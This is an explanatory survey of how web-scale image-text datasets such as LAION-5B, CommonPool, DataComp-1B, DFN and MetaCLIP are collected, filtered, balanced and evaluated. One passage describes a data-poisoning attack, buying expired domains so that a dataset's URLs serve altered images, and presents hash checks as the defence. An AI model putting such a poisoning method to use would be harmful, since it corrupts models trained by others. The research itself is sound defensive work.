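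ALIGN's training method helps explain why it could tolerate so much noise. Like CLIP, ALIGN only has to pick out the right text for an image from thousands of others. One text in its training data is "file london barge race 2 jpg", and "london barge race" is enough to make the match. A program learning to write captions from the same text would learn to write "file" and "jpg" too.

Conceptual Captions was designed for caption writing, and its strict rules worked well for that task. Sharma and Soricut compared it with COCO, which has 120,000 images with five human-written captions each, by training two model designs on each dataset separately. For both designs, human raters shown Flickr photographs from neither dataset preferred the captions from the models trained on Conceptual Captions. But even for caption writing, Changpinyo and colleagues found that pretraining on the larger, noisier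 CC12M gave better results than pretraining on Conceptual Captions.

The effect of the number of pairs is less clear when comparing ALIGN with CLIP. ALIGN had 4.5 times as many pairs, but its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 76.4%, almost the same as CLIP's 76.2%. ALIGN was better at finding the right COCO image for a caption, ranking it first 45.6% of the time compared with 37.8% for CLIP. The two models also used different encoders, so these results don't isolate how much using a list of queries to choose the pairs helped CLIP.

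## From a web crawl to billions of pairs: LAION-5B and CommonPool

Google and OpenAI did not release the image-text pairs used to train ALIGN and CLIP, but OpenAI did release trained CLIP models. In 2021, volunteers from the nonprofit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) used one of these models to select pairs from Common Crawl, coordinating the work on a public chat server. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes LAION's datasets as the most common open replacement for CLIP's training data.

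LAION began with a smaller dataset, LAION-400M. As Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues explain in *LAION-400M* (2021), their program collected images with alt-text, dropped texts under 5 characters and image files under 5 kilobytes, and skipped repeated combinations of address and text. It then computed a CLIP score for each remaining pair and discarded pairs that scored below 0.3, a cut-off the team chose by looking at examples. About 413 million pairs remained, roughly half of them with images at least 256 pixels on both sides.

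### LAION-5B's pipeline

For LAION-5B, the team ran much the same process on far more pages. Common Crawl publishes a snapshot of the web about once a month, and each recent one held around 3 billion pages and 300 terabytes of data. It also publishes metadata files that list the images on each page. Schuhmann and colleagues searched these files for image tags, the HTML code that places a picture on a page, and kept the ones with alt-text. Each of these tags gives the picture's address and alt-text but does not contain the picture.

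A language detector then sorted the texts into English, another language, or no clear language. The last group was mostly short names of products and places, such as "Europe, Italy", but the detector also put an English headline about a pop singer's break-up there.

To fetch the images, the team ran about 300 small cloud machines, each with 1 gigabyte of memory. A central database held the links, which the machines processed in batches of 10,000 at 10 to 15 minutes per batch. Together they could try 200,000 to 300,000 links a minute. At the faster rate, 50 billion links would take

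$$\frac{50{,}000{,}000{,}000}{300{,}000\times 1{,}440}\approx 116\ \text{days}$$

and at the slower rate about 174 days. This roughly fits the team's dates for the work, September 2021 to January 2022.

After removing very short texts, very small files, and images that were too large, repeated or possibly malicious, the team computed CLIP scores. For English texts, it used ViT-B/32, one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models, and discarded pairs that scored below 0.28. For all other texts, it used a multilingual CLIP model that other researchers had built and a cut-off of 0.26. The lower cut-off is not necessarily more lenient, because the two models can give the same pair different scores. Schuhmann and colleagues do not explain how they chose either cut-off.

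The result was 2.32 billion pairs in English, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages (most commonly Russian and French), and 1.27 billion with no clear language.

ViT-B/32 can process about 1,800 images a second on one high-end graphics chip, so it would need about 320 days to process 50 billion images, compared with 790 years for a person. OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 processes 312 images a second and would need about five years. Schuhmann and colleagues suspect that the larger model would have produced a cleaner dataset, but it was not yet available when the work began.

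### Tagging unsafe images instead of removing them

Schuhmann and colleagues used CLIP vectors to find and remove images that might be illegal. They kept pornographic, violent and hateful material but attached scores to it so that users could filter it themselves. They wanted to encourage research on filtering, which needs examples of what a filter should catch. They also argue that cultures disagree about what is offensive, that the right filter depends on the task, and that automatic detectors both miss harmful images and flag harmless ones. Because flagged images stay in the dataset, users can still use those that were flagged by mistake.

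To train its main detector, the team searched LAION-400M for images that matched keywords in five categories, two safe (ordinary images and drawings) and three sexual. Adding some images from other collections brought the total to about 682,000 examples. On test images that people had checked, an early version caught 96.5% of the sexual images and wrongly flagged 8% of the safe ones. The version used for the release flagged about 3% of LAION-5B's images, or roughly 175 million. A separate program, Q16, tagged violence, weapons and hate, but it could also flag Halloween costumes and scenes from films or games.

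Tags protect only the users who apply them, and the filter for illegal images missed some. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025), LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. It released a version without the detected links in August 2024.

### Where CommonPool's candidates went

Gadre and colleagues, including several LAION members, built CommonPool in a similar way, but published each pair's CLIP scores without applying a cut-off. They read Common Crawl's metadata files from 2014 to November 2022, removed repeated combinations of image address and text, and shuffled the rest.

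| Stage | Pairs left | Lost at this stage | Reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 88 billion | – | – |
| Download attempted | 40 billion | 55% | The team did not try the other links |
| Downloaded | 16.8 billion | 58% | Dead links, and websites that limited automated downloads |
| After safety filters | 13.6 billion | 19% | A program flagged the text or the image |
| After comparison with test sets | 13.1 billion | 4% | The image resembled a test image |
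| Final sample | 12.8 billion | 2% | Random selection |

About 75 billion possible pairs were left out of CommonPool, 71 billion of them before any program analyzed the image. Skipping links at random does not change the mix of images, but failed downloads can, because they are probably more common for old pages and websites that restrict crawlers.

For the safety filters, the team used a language model called Detoxify to score each text from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, such as insult, threat and obscenity. They discarded a pair if any score exceeded 0.1. They chose this threshold after testing several on a million texts and checking some of the results by hand. At 0.01, Detoxify would have flagged 35% of the texts as insults, compared with 1.4% at 0.1. The filter still had trouble with innuendo, acronyms and texts in various languages.

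CommonPool's image detector was a retrained version of LAION's. At the chosen cut-off, it flagged 14.4% of a random sample of 40,000 images, while Google's commercial detector flagged 3.5%. CommonPool's filter therefore probably removed many harmless pictures, which LAION's team had avoided by tagging images instead of removing them.

To keep copies of test images out of the pool, Gadre and colleagues used a model designed to recognise edited copies. On a benchmark, 90% of the matches it flagged were real, and it found 80% of the real copies. It flagged about 2.8% of the downloaded images, or 470 million. Judging by the size of a sample the team drew, the test sets held only about 700,000 images, so there were around 670 matches for each test image. Some test images may appear many times on the web, but many of the matches were probably false. Real copies are likely to be much rarer in a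 web crawl than in a benchmark, so false matches make up a larger share of the total.

CommonPool also helps to interpret the LAION-5B team's report that its CLIP cut-offs removed 90% of candidates. When Gadre and colleagues applied LAION's rule for English pairs to CommonPool, about 10% of the pool passed, whereas LAION-5B's English pairs are less than 5% of its 50 billion candidates. The 50 billion may have included dead links, which could explain the difference. If only 42% led to an image, as with CommonPool, LAION's team had about 21 billion images, and its English pairs were 11% of those. The cut-offs would then have removed about 72% of the downloaded pairs, rather than 90%. But *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of CLIP filtering, treats the 50 billion as pairs already downloaded, in which case the difference needs another explanation.

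### One web page in both pipelines

Suppose that Common Crawl has visited the website of a small hotel, which has three images:

- a photograph of a lighthouse, 900 by 600 pixels, with the alt-text "Lighthouse at dusk from the harbour wall"
- a photograph of the breakfast room, with "Book direct and save 10%"
- the hotel's logo, with "logo"

LAION's program finds all three tags, and one of the small machines downloads the images. The pipeline discards the logo because its text has only four characters, and the breakfast room because its CLIP score of 0.16 is too low. The lighthouse scores 0.31 and passes. Its new row in LAION-5B lists the image's address, text, width, height and CLIP score, along with low scores for sexual content and watermarks.

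CommonPool had no minimum text length, so all three images are among the 88 billion possible pairs. There is a 45% chance that the team tries each image's link. If the download works, the program shrinks the lighthouse photograph to 512 by 341 pixels, because no side can be longer than 512. None of the images is offensive or resembles a test image, so each then has a 98% chance of being in the final sample. The lighthouse and the logo each have about a 44% chance of ending up in CommonPool.

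### The human decisions that remain

Programs made every decision about the hotel's images, but people's earlier choices determined the outcome. Someone at the hotel wrote the alt-text, and if they had typed "view" for the lighthouse image, LAION-5B would not contain that image.

OpenAI's staff also influenced the result, because CLIP learned what a good match looks like from OpenAI's unreleased pairs. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot easily assess the bias those pairs introduce. If CLIP had been trained on few pictures of Ethiopian food, for example, it might give accurate captions for such pictures low scores, and LAION-5B would then have few of them too. *Who's in and who's out?* describes how researchers train new CLIP models on the filtered pairs, so a gap in OpenAI's data could carry over into models that OpenAI had no part in.

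The curators chose the cut-offs by looking at examples. LAION-400M's curators looked at pairs with different scores, and CommonPool's looked at texts that Detoxify had flagged. To remove a bad pair that scores just above a cut-off, a curator has to raise the cut-off, which also removes good pairs, or add another rule.

A CLIP cut-off also doesn't test whether a text is acceptable. Schuhmann and colleagues mention an earlier audit that found some images scored higher with an offensive description than with a harmless one.

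### Releasing addresses instead of images

Both teams released their datasets as indexes of image URLs. According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), curators publish only the URLs because of privacy, copyright and the size of the images, which for LAION-5B would be several hundred terabytes. Users download the images with img2dataset, a free program that LAION's volunteers developed. Ten machines can download LAION-5B in about a week.

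Every link in CommonPool worked when the team downloaded the images, between December 2022 and March 2023. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues tried to download a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, and 21.4% of the links failed. About a fifth of the failures happened because websites refused access. If the sample is typical, the full pool had lost 2.7 billion pairs in a little over two years, or about 10% a year.

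Two teams that download the same index at different times therefore train on different data. If the later team's model is worse, the cause may be its method or the loss of useful images. The later team cannot get the original images from the datasets' creators, because LAION's team did not keep the images it downloaded and, for safety reasons, CommonPool's team does not distribute its own.

Curators can avoid this if they have the right to store and share the images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose maintainers keep their own copies of the images because they understand them to be in the public domain. When they have to remove an image, they replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. The paper cites a Pew Research finding that about 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were gone a decade later.

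### Images that change after selection

A link can also keep working but lead to a different picture. If the hotel replaces the lighthouse photograph with a Christmas greeting at the same address, new users of LAION-5B will get the greeting paired with the text "Lighthouse at dusk from the harbour wall". The index will still list the photograph's CLIP score of 0.31.

Carlini and colleagues compared the original Conceptual Captions images from 2018 with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical files. Websites often resize or recompress their pictures, so many of the other 1.8 million probably looked much the same.

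For LAION-400M, only the CLIP vectors of the original images were available for comparison. Five months after the release, the vectors of 175 million images had changed noticeably, and four months later the number had risen to 183 million. If websites had replaced images at a steady rate, the second figure should have been much higher, so much of the first difference probably came from how the images were downloaded or resized.

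Someone could also change images on purpose so that a model trained on them learns particular mistakes, an attack called data poisoning. Carlini and colleagues point out that a domain name expires if its owner stops paying for it, and whoever registers it next controls what users download from its addresses. They found that 0.29% of the images in LAION-5B's English part and 0.71% of those in LAION-400M were on expired domains. The share was 6.48% for PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. Earlier research had shown that altering a far smaller share of the training data can be enough, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that such an attack would be practical and cheap. They looked for signs of one in Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M and found none.

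As a defence, they recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one pixel does. The download program computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the image if it does not match the published hash. CommonPool included hashes from the start, and the curators of Conceptual Captions, CC12M and LAION's datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them.

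The check rejects harmless changes as well as attacks. In 2023, it would have kept only a third of the original images in Conceptual Captions. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to match one. A hash also shows only that a file matches the one the curators hashed. Nobody saved LAION-400M's original files, so its hashes must come from a later download and can't reveal changes made before then.

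## Filtering with a trained model, and how filters are compared

LAION's curators could tell by looking at examples whether a text fitted its image, but not whether the pair would improve a model. Testing that requires training models on differently filtered data and comparing them. Results published before 2023 were of little help because teams usually changed the model, the training and the data at the same time.

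### The DataComp experiment

Gadre and colleagues built CommonPool for DataComp, a benchmark in which only the training data varies. In its main track, each team picks a subset of the same pool. A standard program trains a CLIP model on the subset, using the same architecture and settings for every team, and measures the model's zero-shot performance on 38 tests. These include classifying ImageNet photos, satellite images and tissue samples, and retrieving the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption.

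DataComp has four scales, with pools of 12.8 million, 128 million, 1.28 billion and 12.8 billion pairs. Training at the largest scale takes 81 hours on 512 high-end graphics chips. At the smallest, it takes about 4 hours on one chip, so teams with little money can also take part.

All models at a given scale train on the same number of samples, counting repeats, and that number equals the size of the pool. Suppose one team keeps 6.4 billion of the 12.8 billion pairs and another keeps 3.2 billion. The training program goes through the first dataset twice and the second four times, so both models train on 12.8 billion samples. If it went through each dataset only once, the second team's model would get half as much training and might do worse for that reason alone. Requiring every team to keep the same number of pairs would take away one of the main choices in designing a filter, which is how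 much to discard.

Gadre and colleagues tried several simple filters:

- The basic filter keeps English texts above a minimum length whose images are neither small nor very elongated.
- The text-based filter keeps English texts that contain the name of an ImageNet class.
- The image-based filter sorts the pool's images into 100,000 groups by their CLIP vectors and keeps the groups closest to ImageNet's training images.
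- The CLIP score filter keeps the 30% of pairs that score highest with OpenAI's ViT-L/14.
- LAION's rule is the one that selected LAION-5B's English pairs.

They also combined the image-based and CLIP score filters, keeping only pairs that passed both. At the largest scale, their main results cover only some of the filters, so the table also includes results from the next scale down.

| Filter | Share of pool kept | ImageNet accuracy, 1.28 billion scale | ImageNet accuracy, 12.8 billion scale | Average of 38 tests, 12.8 billion scale |
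|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45.9% | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| Basic | 23% | 51.6% | – | – |
| Text-based | 25% | 56.1% | – | – |
| Image-based | 23% | 57.2% | – | – |
| LAION's rule | 10% | 55.3% | 75.5% | 63.6% |
| CLIP score | 30% | 57.8% | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| Image-based and CLIP score | 11% | 63.1% | 79.2% | 66.3% |

The combined filter raised ImageNet accuracy at the largest scale by 6.9 points over the unfiltered pool. Repetition alone does not explain the gain, because subsets chosen at random never beat the full pool, and small ones did much worse.

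The 1.4 billion pairs that passed the combined filter make up DataComp-1B. A model trained on this dataset scored 79.2%. With the same architecture and amount of computing, models scored 75.5% when trained on OpenAI's own data and 73.1% when trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. A larger model trained on LAION-2B with nine times as much computing scored 78.5%.

The filter probably accounts for only part of the 6.1-point lead over LAION-2B. When Gadre and colleagues applied LAION's rule to CommonPool, accuracy was 75.5%, so about 3.7 points come from the better filter and 2.4 from other differences. The pools seem about equally good. Training on equal numbers of pairs from each at the 1.28 billion scale gave 55.3% accuracy with CommonPool and 55.7% with LAION-2B. Differences in how the teams trained their models may therefore explain much of the remaining 2.4 points.

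### Text inside the picture

CLIP can recognize some text in images, so it gives a high score to a picture of a book cover captioned with the book's title. A model trained on such pairs learns mostly to read text and little about what objects look like. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand to see how common this is.

| What in the image matches the caption | Share of pairs |
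|---|---|
| The objects or scene, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
| The objects or scene, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Both the objects or scene and the text | 19.1% |
| Only the text | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

LAION's cut-off had removed nearly all the complete mismatches but let through many pairs in which the caption matched only the writing in the image. Because the sample had only 500 pairs, the true share of these text-only matches could be from about 17% to 24%.

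Their remedy, also called T-MARS, covers the text before computing the score. A detector finds the regions that contain writing, and a program fills them with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. CLIP then scores the altered image against the original caption. The program discards the lower-scoring half of the pairs, and models train on the original images from the rest. A wine bottle with "vintage" on its label still matches "vintage wine" when the word is covered, but a plain book cover no longer matches its title. The detector doesn't have to read the text, so it needs about a tenth of the computation of a program that does.

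On a set of 64 million LAION pairs, a small CLIP model reached 20.4% on ImageNet when trained on all of them and 20.1% when trained on the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores. Removing every image whose text overlapped with the caption gave 23.1%, and T-MARS gave 25.8%. Raising the cut-off on the ordinary score did not help because the score was misleading. Maini and colleagues wanted models that recognise objects and scenes, so a model meant to read signs or documents might need some of the pairs they removed.

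Numbers in captions can also distort the score. In *Devil in the Number*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) show a picture of a Samsung phone. CLIP gave its highest score to a caption with the wrong model number and its lowest to a correct caption without a number. This seems to matter less in practice. Ignoring numbers and bracketed text when computing the scores raised ImageNet accuracy at DataComp's smallest scale from 4.5% to 4.6% when they kept 40% of the pairs, but lowered it from 5.0% to 4.8% when they kept 30%.

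A caption can score high as a whole even when one of its phrases has nothing to do with the image. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) describes a filter that replaces individual phrases in a caption to decide whether to keep the image-caption pair.

### Training a model to be the filter

Newer CLIP models classify images better than OpenAI's original, but they are not necessarily better filters. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) used various CLIP models to filter DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, then trained a new model on each selection. A filtering model's own ImageNet accuracy did not predict how well its selection worked. One model whose ImageNet performance was 30% below that of OpenAI's CLIP was just as good a filter.

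A filter's usefulness depended on the data it was trained on. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million pairs from CC12M, the more loosely filtered successor to Conceptual Captions, then replaced a growing share of them with unfiltered web pairs. The filters' ImageNet accuracy declined gradually, but their usefulness as filters dropped as soon as the mix included even a small share of unfiltered pairs. Their selections were then only slightly better than unfiltered data.

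A likely reason is that a model can classify a photograph of a dog just by scoring "dog" above the other class names, but to filter, it also has to give bad pairs low scores. A model trained on pairs such as a breakfast room captioned "Book direct and save 10%" has learned to treat them as matches.

A filter can be small and learn from relatively little data, as long as the data is clean. Fang and colleagues trained one on three public collections with about 30 million pairs in total. At the 128 million scale, a model trained on the pairs this filter selected scored 30.7% on ImageNet, compared with 28.5% when the pairs were selected by OpenAI's model of the same size as the filter, which had learned from 400 million pairs.

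They started their best filter from OpenAI's model, trained it on 357 million pairs with captions that people had verified, and then fine-tuned it on the training images of ImageNet and two captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr30k. This brings back human checking, but of the examples the filter learned from rather than the pairs it selected. Training the filter took less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train the final models.

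Fang and colleagues used this filter to select the top 15% of CommonPool as DFN-2B. A much larger model trained on DFN-2B reached 81.4% on ImageNet and an average of 66.9% on the 38 tests, compared with 79.2% and 66.3% for DataComp-1B. Adding the 357 million verified pairs to the training data did not improve the results, so the clean data was more useful for training the filter than for training the final model. The team also filtered another 30 billion web pairs to make DFN-5B, and a still larger model trained on it reached 84.4% on ImageNet.

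How much a better dataset helps depends on how the model is trained. *MobileCLIP2* (2025) compares 12 million pairs from DFN-5B with 12 million from DataComp-1B. The DFN pairs gave gains of up to 6% in ordinary training, but only up to 1.4% when the model also learned from other models' outputs and machine-written captions.

Classification accuracy can still indicate how well a model filters when the training data stays the same. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) compared versions of one model saved at different points in its training and found that the versions that classified better also filtered better.

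### How strict a filter should be

Gadre and colleagues found that stricter filtering helps only up to a point. When they filtered DataComp's pool by CLIP score alone, keeping about 30% of the pairs worked best, although the benchmark's best simple filter discarded 89% of the pool.

The benchmark also tests only one amount of training relative to the size of the pool. At every scale, the number of samples seen in training equals the number of candidate pairs, so a model sees each pair that passes the combined filter about nine times. Filters ranked similarly at different scales, but a different filter might be best if models trained for longer on the same pool.

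Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, trained models on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, with and without filtering, for between 32 million and 640 million samples. At 128 million samples, DataComp's usual amount for a pool this size, the data kept by LAION's rule beat the unfiltered pool by 7.5 points, averaged over 18 tests. Its lead shrank with more training, and beyond about 450 million samples the unfiltered pool gave better results. By that point, training had used each pair in the filtered set about 35 times, but each pair in the full pool only three or four times.

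They explain the reversal by the falling value of repeated data. In their model, the error after $n$ samples is

$$y=a\,n^{b}+d$$

where $b$ is negative, and the error falls faster the further $b$ is from zero. Each further pass over the same data brings $b$ closer to zero:

$$b_{k+1}=b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here $b_{k+1}$ applies after $k$ earlier passes, and $\tau$ is the number of passes that halves it. The value of $b$ starts at about −0.18 for the tenth of the pool with the highest T-MARS scores and at −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. If $\tau$ were 4, the best tenth's value would have weakened to −0.09 by its fifth pass, and new pairs from the fourth-best tenth would be more useful than repeating pairs from the best. Goyal and colleagues found that this crossover came after about four passes.

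They estimated the best share of the pool to keep for ImageNet accuracy:

| Samples seen in training | Best share to keep |
|---|---|
| Up to about 100 million | Top 10% |
| 100 to 350 million | Top 20% |
| Over 350 million | Top 30% |

These figures come from a single pool size and may not hold for billions of pairs. Goyal and colleagues suggest that good data from a larger pool might stay useful through more repetitions, because doubling a dataset quadruples the number of image-text comparisons available for CLIP's training.

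Nicolicioiu and colleagues found the same reversal with a pool of 11.5 million pairs, using OpenAI's CLIP to select the top 30%. After 12.8 million training samples, the filtered data gave an average score of 15.8% on the 38 tests, compared with 13.5% for the unfiltered data. After eight times as much training, the filtered data was behind, at 17.3% compared with 19.0%. By then, the model had trained on each selected pair about 30 times.

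The best results in that experiment came from keeping the whole pool but showing the selected pairs twice as often as the rest. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 9.0% to 9.8%. The average rose by 0.6 points, but that was less than the variation between runs. A model trained from scratch also worked in place of OpenAI's. When it repeatedly chose its own top 30%, the final mix gave 9.9%. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested pools of at most 128 million pairs, and nobody has shown that the method works with billions.

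Research on text for language models has produced mixed results. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking most of them. But *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend in the best filtering cut-off as computing increases.

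A team with more computing power can also collect more candidates instead of loosening its filter. Fang and colleagues did this for DFN-5B. The largest model they trained on it used 39 billion samples at standard resolution, so each pair was used only about eight times.

### Filters that learn from the yardstick

The highest ImageNet score at DataComp's 128 million scale in a 2025 comparison was 40.1%, against 17.6% for the unfiltered pool. It came from Shechter and Carmon (2025), in *Filter Like You Test*, who trained a filter to choose pairs that improve a model's performance on labelled examples:

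1. A scoring model gives a weight to each pair in a batch.
2. A CLIP model takes one training step, in which pairs with higher weights count for more.
3. The program measures the updated CLIP model's error on ImageNet's training images.
4. It adjusts the scoring model to give more weight to pairs that reduce this error.

This filter alone reached only 31.6%. Shechter and Carmon used the same procedure to combine 12 existing scores, including CLIP scores and their own version of a data filtering network (DFN), and reached 35.9%. The last gain came from repeating the highest-scoring pairs, some up to 56 times. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) also gets its best DataComp result by pooling the selections of its own classifier and DFN.

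If researchers use ImageNet both to build a filter and to judge it, the comparison is partly circular. DataComp's image-based filter keeps pictures similar to ImageNet's, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned their filter on ImageNet, and Shechter and Carmon trained theirs to reduce error on ImageNet. None of the three methods used the test images, and Gadre and colleagues had removed likely copies of the test images from the pool. But all three methods favour the kinds of objects and photographs that ImageNet contains, so they should do better on ImageNet than on other tests.

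The published scores fit this expectation:

| Change to the filter | Scale | ImageNet accuracy | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the image-based filter to the CLIP score filter | 128 million | 27.3% to 29.7% | 32.8% to 32.8% |
| The same change | 12.8 billion | 76.4% to 79.2% | 65.0% to 66.3% |
| Fine-tuning the data filtering network on ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k | 1.28 billion | 62.4% to 67.8% | 55.0% to 56.0% |
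| Repeating the highest-scoring pairs, by Shechter and Carmon | 128 million | 35.9% to 40.1% | 37.1% to 37.5% |

Such filters have an advantage even in the average score, because the 38 tests include ImageNet and six variants of it. In the table's first row, ImageNet accuracy rose by 2.4 points and accuracy on the variants by an average of 0.9. Since the overall average did not change, scores on the other 31 tests must have fallen by an average of about 0.25 points.

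ImageNet accuracy can still separate bad filters from good ones, since it had a correlation of 0.99 with the 38-test average across all the datasets that Gadre and colleagues tried. It is less reliable for choosing among the best filters. Shechter and Carmon's top ImageNet result came with an average of 37.5%, while a version with less repetition scored lower on ImageNet (39.5%) but higher on average (37.8%).

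The gains from fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet also go beyond memorisation. When Fang and colleagues added ImageNet's training images directly to the training data, accuracy rose on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but not on drawings or photographs of objects in unusual settings. Fine-tuning the filter instead raised accuracy on all these tests. These all use ImageNet's classes, however, so they can't measure whether the filter discarded pictures of other things.

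In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) show that whether a filter appears to help can depend on the test. They compared training on English pairs only, a condition in most of DataComp's simple filters, with training on pairs in all languages after translating the text into English. Each model trained on 10 billion samples. Models trained on the English-only data scored higher on ImageNet (70.4% against 68.2%) and on COCO retrieval, but lower on recognising landmarks around the world (43.8% against 49.5%) and household objects from many countries (48.5% against 50.0%).

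The same problem affects decisions about how much data to collect. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) compared 10 billion pairs with 100 billion, using minimal filtering and the same amount of training. The larger set made no significant difference on ImageNet, COCO and similar tests. But it raised one model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% at identifying where photographs of household items came from, given ten examples per place.

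## Balancing concepts and removing duplicates

A filter that scores each image-caption pair separately doesn't account for how many similar pairs the dataset already has. A web crawl contains many images of a few subjects and few images of most others, and hundreds of sites may use the same picture. If ten million dog photographs have good captions, all of them pass. Much of the model's training is then on dogs and little is on rare subjects, which models usually recognise less well. Balancing limits common subjects' share of the dataset, and deduplication removes repeated images.

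### Capping common concepts in MetaCLIP

For CLIP, OpenAI limited each of its 500,000 queries to 20,000 pairs. The MetaCLIP team at Meta built a similar list of concepts from OpenAI's description and turned the limit into a procedure that anyone can run on a web crawl:

1. Search each text for every concept on the list, and discard the pair if the text contains none.
2. Count how many texts in the pool contain each concept.
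3. Use this count to calculate a probability of keeping a pair that mentions the concept.
4. Make a separate random draw for each concept in a pair's text, and keep the pair if at least one draw succeeds.

*MicroCLIP* (2026), which applies the same rule to microscope images, gives the probability for a concept $e$ as

$$p_{\text{keep}}(e)=\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n(e)}\right)$$

where $n(e)$ is the number of matches and $t$ is the cap. The MetaCLIP team used a cap of 20,000 to select 400 million pairs.

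Suppose 10 million texts contain "dog" and 3,000 contain "numbat", a small Australian marsupial. Each "dog" match is kept with probability 20,000/10,000,000 = 0.002, which leaves about 20,000. For "numbat", 20,000/3,000 is more than 1, so every match is kept. "Dog" matches were about 3,300 times as common as "numbat" matches in the pool, but are only about 7 times as common afterwards.

A text that mentions both "dog" and "numbat" is always kept. If "beach" has 5 million matches, its probability is 0.004, and a text with both "dog" and "beach" has a $1-0.998\times0.996$ chance of being kept, or about 0.6%. Because a dog picture can also be kept through other words in its text, the final number of dog pairs will be somewhat above 20,000. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes the procedure as resampling that brings the keywords closer to equal frequency. It cannot make them equal because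 it cannot add pairs for rare keywords such as "numbat".

MetaCLIP uses no CLIP scores, so OpenAI's unreleased pairs affect the selection only through OpenAI's published description of how it collected them. But the procedure ignores the images, so a picture of a bag of dog food counts towards "dog", and crane birds and construction cranes share one cap.

With the same model and training settings, a model trained on MetaCLIP's 400 million image-text pairs reached 70.8% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for one trained on OpenAI's data. Balancing may not explain the whole gain, because MetaCLIP's pairs came from Common Crawl and OpenAI never named its sources. Using 1 billion pairs with the same amount of training raised accuracy to 72.4%.

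For a version with 2.5 billion pairs, the team raised the cap to 170,000. Within a given pool, a higher cap adds pairs only for concepts that had exceeded the old cap, so a larger selection is also less balanced.

The drawback of balancing is that the dataset no longer reflects how often things occur. Suppose a blurry picture fits "numbat" ten times better than "dog". A classifier that had learned the pool's frequencies would still give "dog" about 330 times the probability of "numbat". One that had learned the balanced frequencies would give "numbat" 1.5 times the probability of "dog", and would usually be wrong about blurry animals in ordinary photographs.

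### Extending the method to other languages

MetaCLIP's list is in English, but about 60% of the web is not, according to the project page for *Meta CLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Meta CLIP 2* extended the approach to text from around the world. This was difficult because there was no method for selecting and balancing pairs in other languages, and because multilingual CLIP models tended to perform worse than English-only ones. An English list finds few matches in Swahili texts, and a cap suited to English would rarely limit a Swahili word, even one that dominates the Swahili pairs.

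The resulting models still handle some languages much better than others. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) tested one on finding the right caption for each of 1,000 images. The model ranked the right caption first 79.8% of the time in languages with plenty of online text, but 44.1% in five languages with little, and 22.1% in Swahili. Google's SigLIP 2 scored 21.7% in the languages with little text.

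Replacing one of the text encoder's internal vectors with the corresponding vector from English text raised the figure from 44.1% to 73.4%. This suggests that the model represents the pictures well enough and fails mainly at processing the captions.

### Choosing images by their resemblance to curated ones

Some models learn from images alone, without labels or captions, an approach called self-supervised learning. Meta's DINOv2, for example, is trained to produce similar outputs for several crops of the same picture. The choice of images still affects how well such models learn. In *Divide and Contrast*, Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021) found that models learned much less useful features from Flickr photographs than from ImageNet. They suspected that the cause was Flickr's more diverse and uneven mix of subjects.

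Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, therefore selected web images that resembled those in existing datasets. They started with 1.3 billion images from a public web crawl and removed near-copies, which left 1.1 billion. They then removed images too similar to those in the datasets they planned to test on, which left 744 million. From these they chose images in two ways:

- For datasets of more than a million images, they took the nearest web images to each one, measured by the cosine similarity of the images' vectors. They took 4 for each image in the full ImageNet and 32 for each training image in the 1,000-class challenge.
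- For smaller datasets, they sorted the web images into 100,000 clusters and took 10,000 images from every cluster that matched more than three of the dataset's images. They kept at most a million per dataset.

The second method could match a small dataset to a very large number of web images. A dataset of 3,680 photographs of cat and dog breeds matched 2.75 million, which the team cut to a million.

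The finished collection, LVD-142M, has 142 million images. The full ImageNet makes up 14.2 million of them, and another 97.8 million were included because they resemble ImageNet pictures. Together, these two groups make up 79% of the collection. The model that measured the resemblance had been trained on ImageNet.

The pipeline used no labels, but choices people made for ImageNet still shaped the result. If the challenge's 120 dog breeds are classes of average size, the pipeline retrieved nearly 5 million web images for their pictures alone. *Automated data curation for self-supervised learning in underwater acoustic analysis* (2025) makes a similar objection, that the method is called self-supervised but needs a large labelled dataset to match against.

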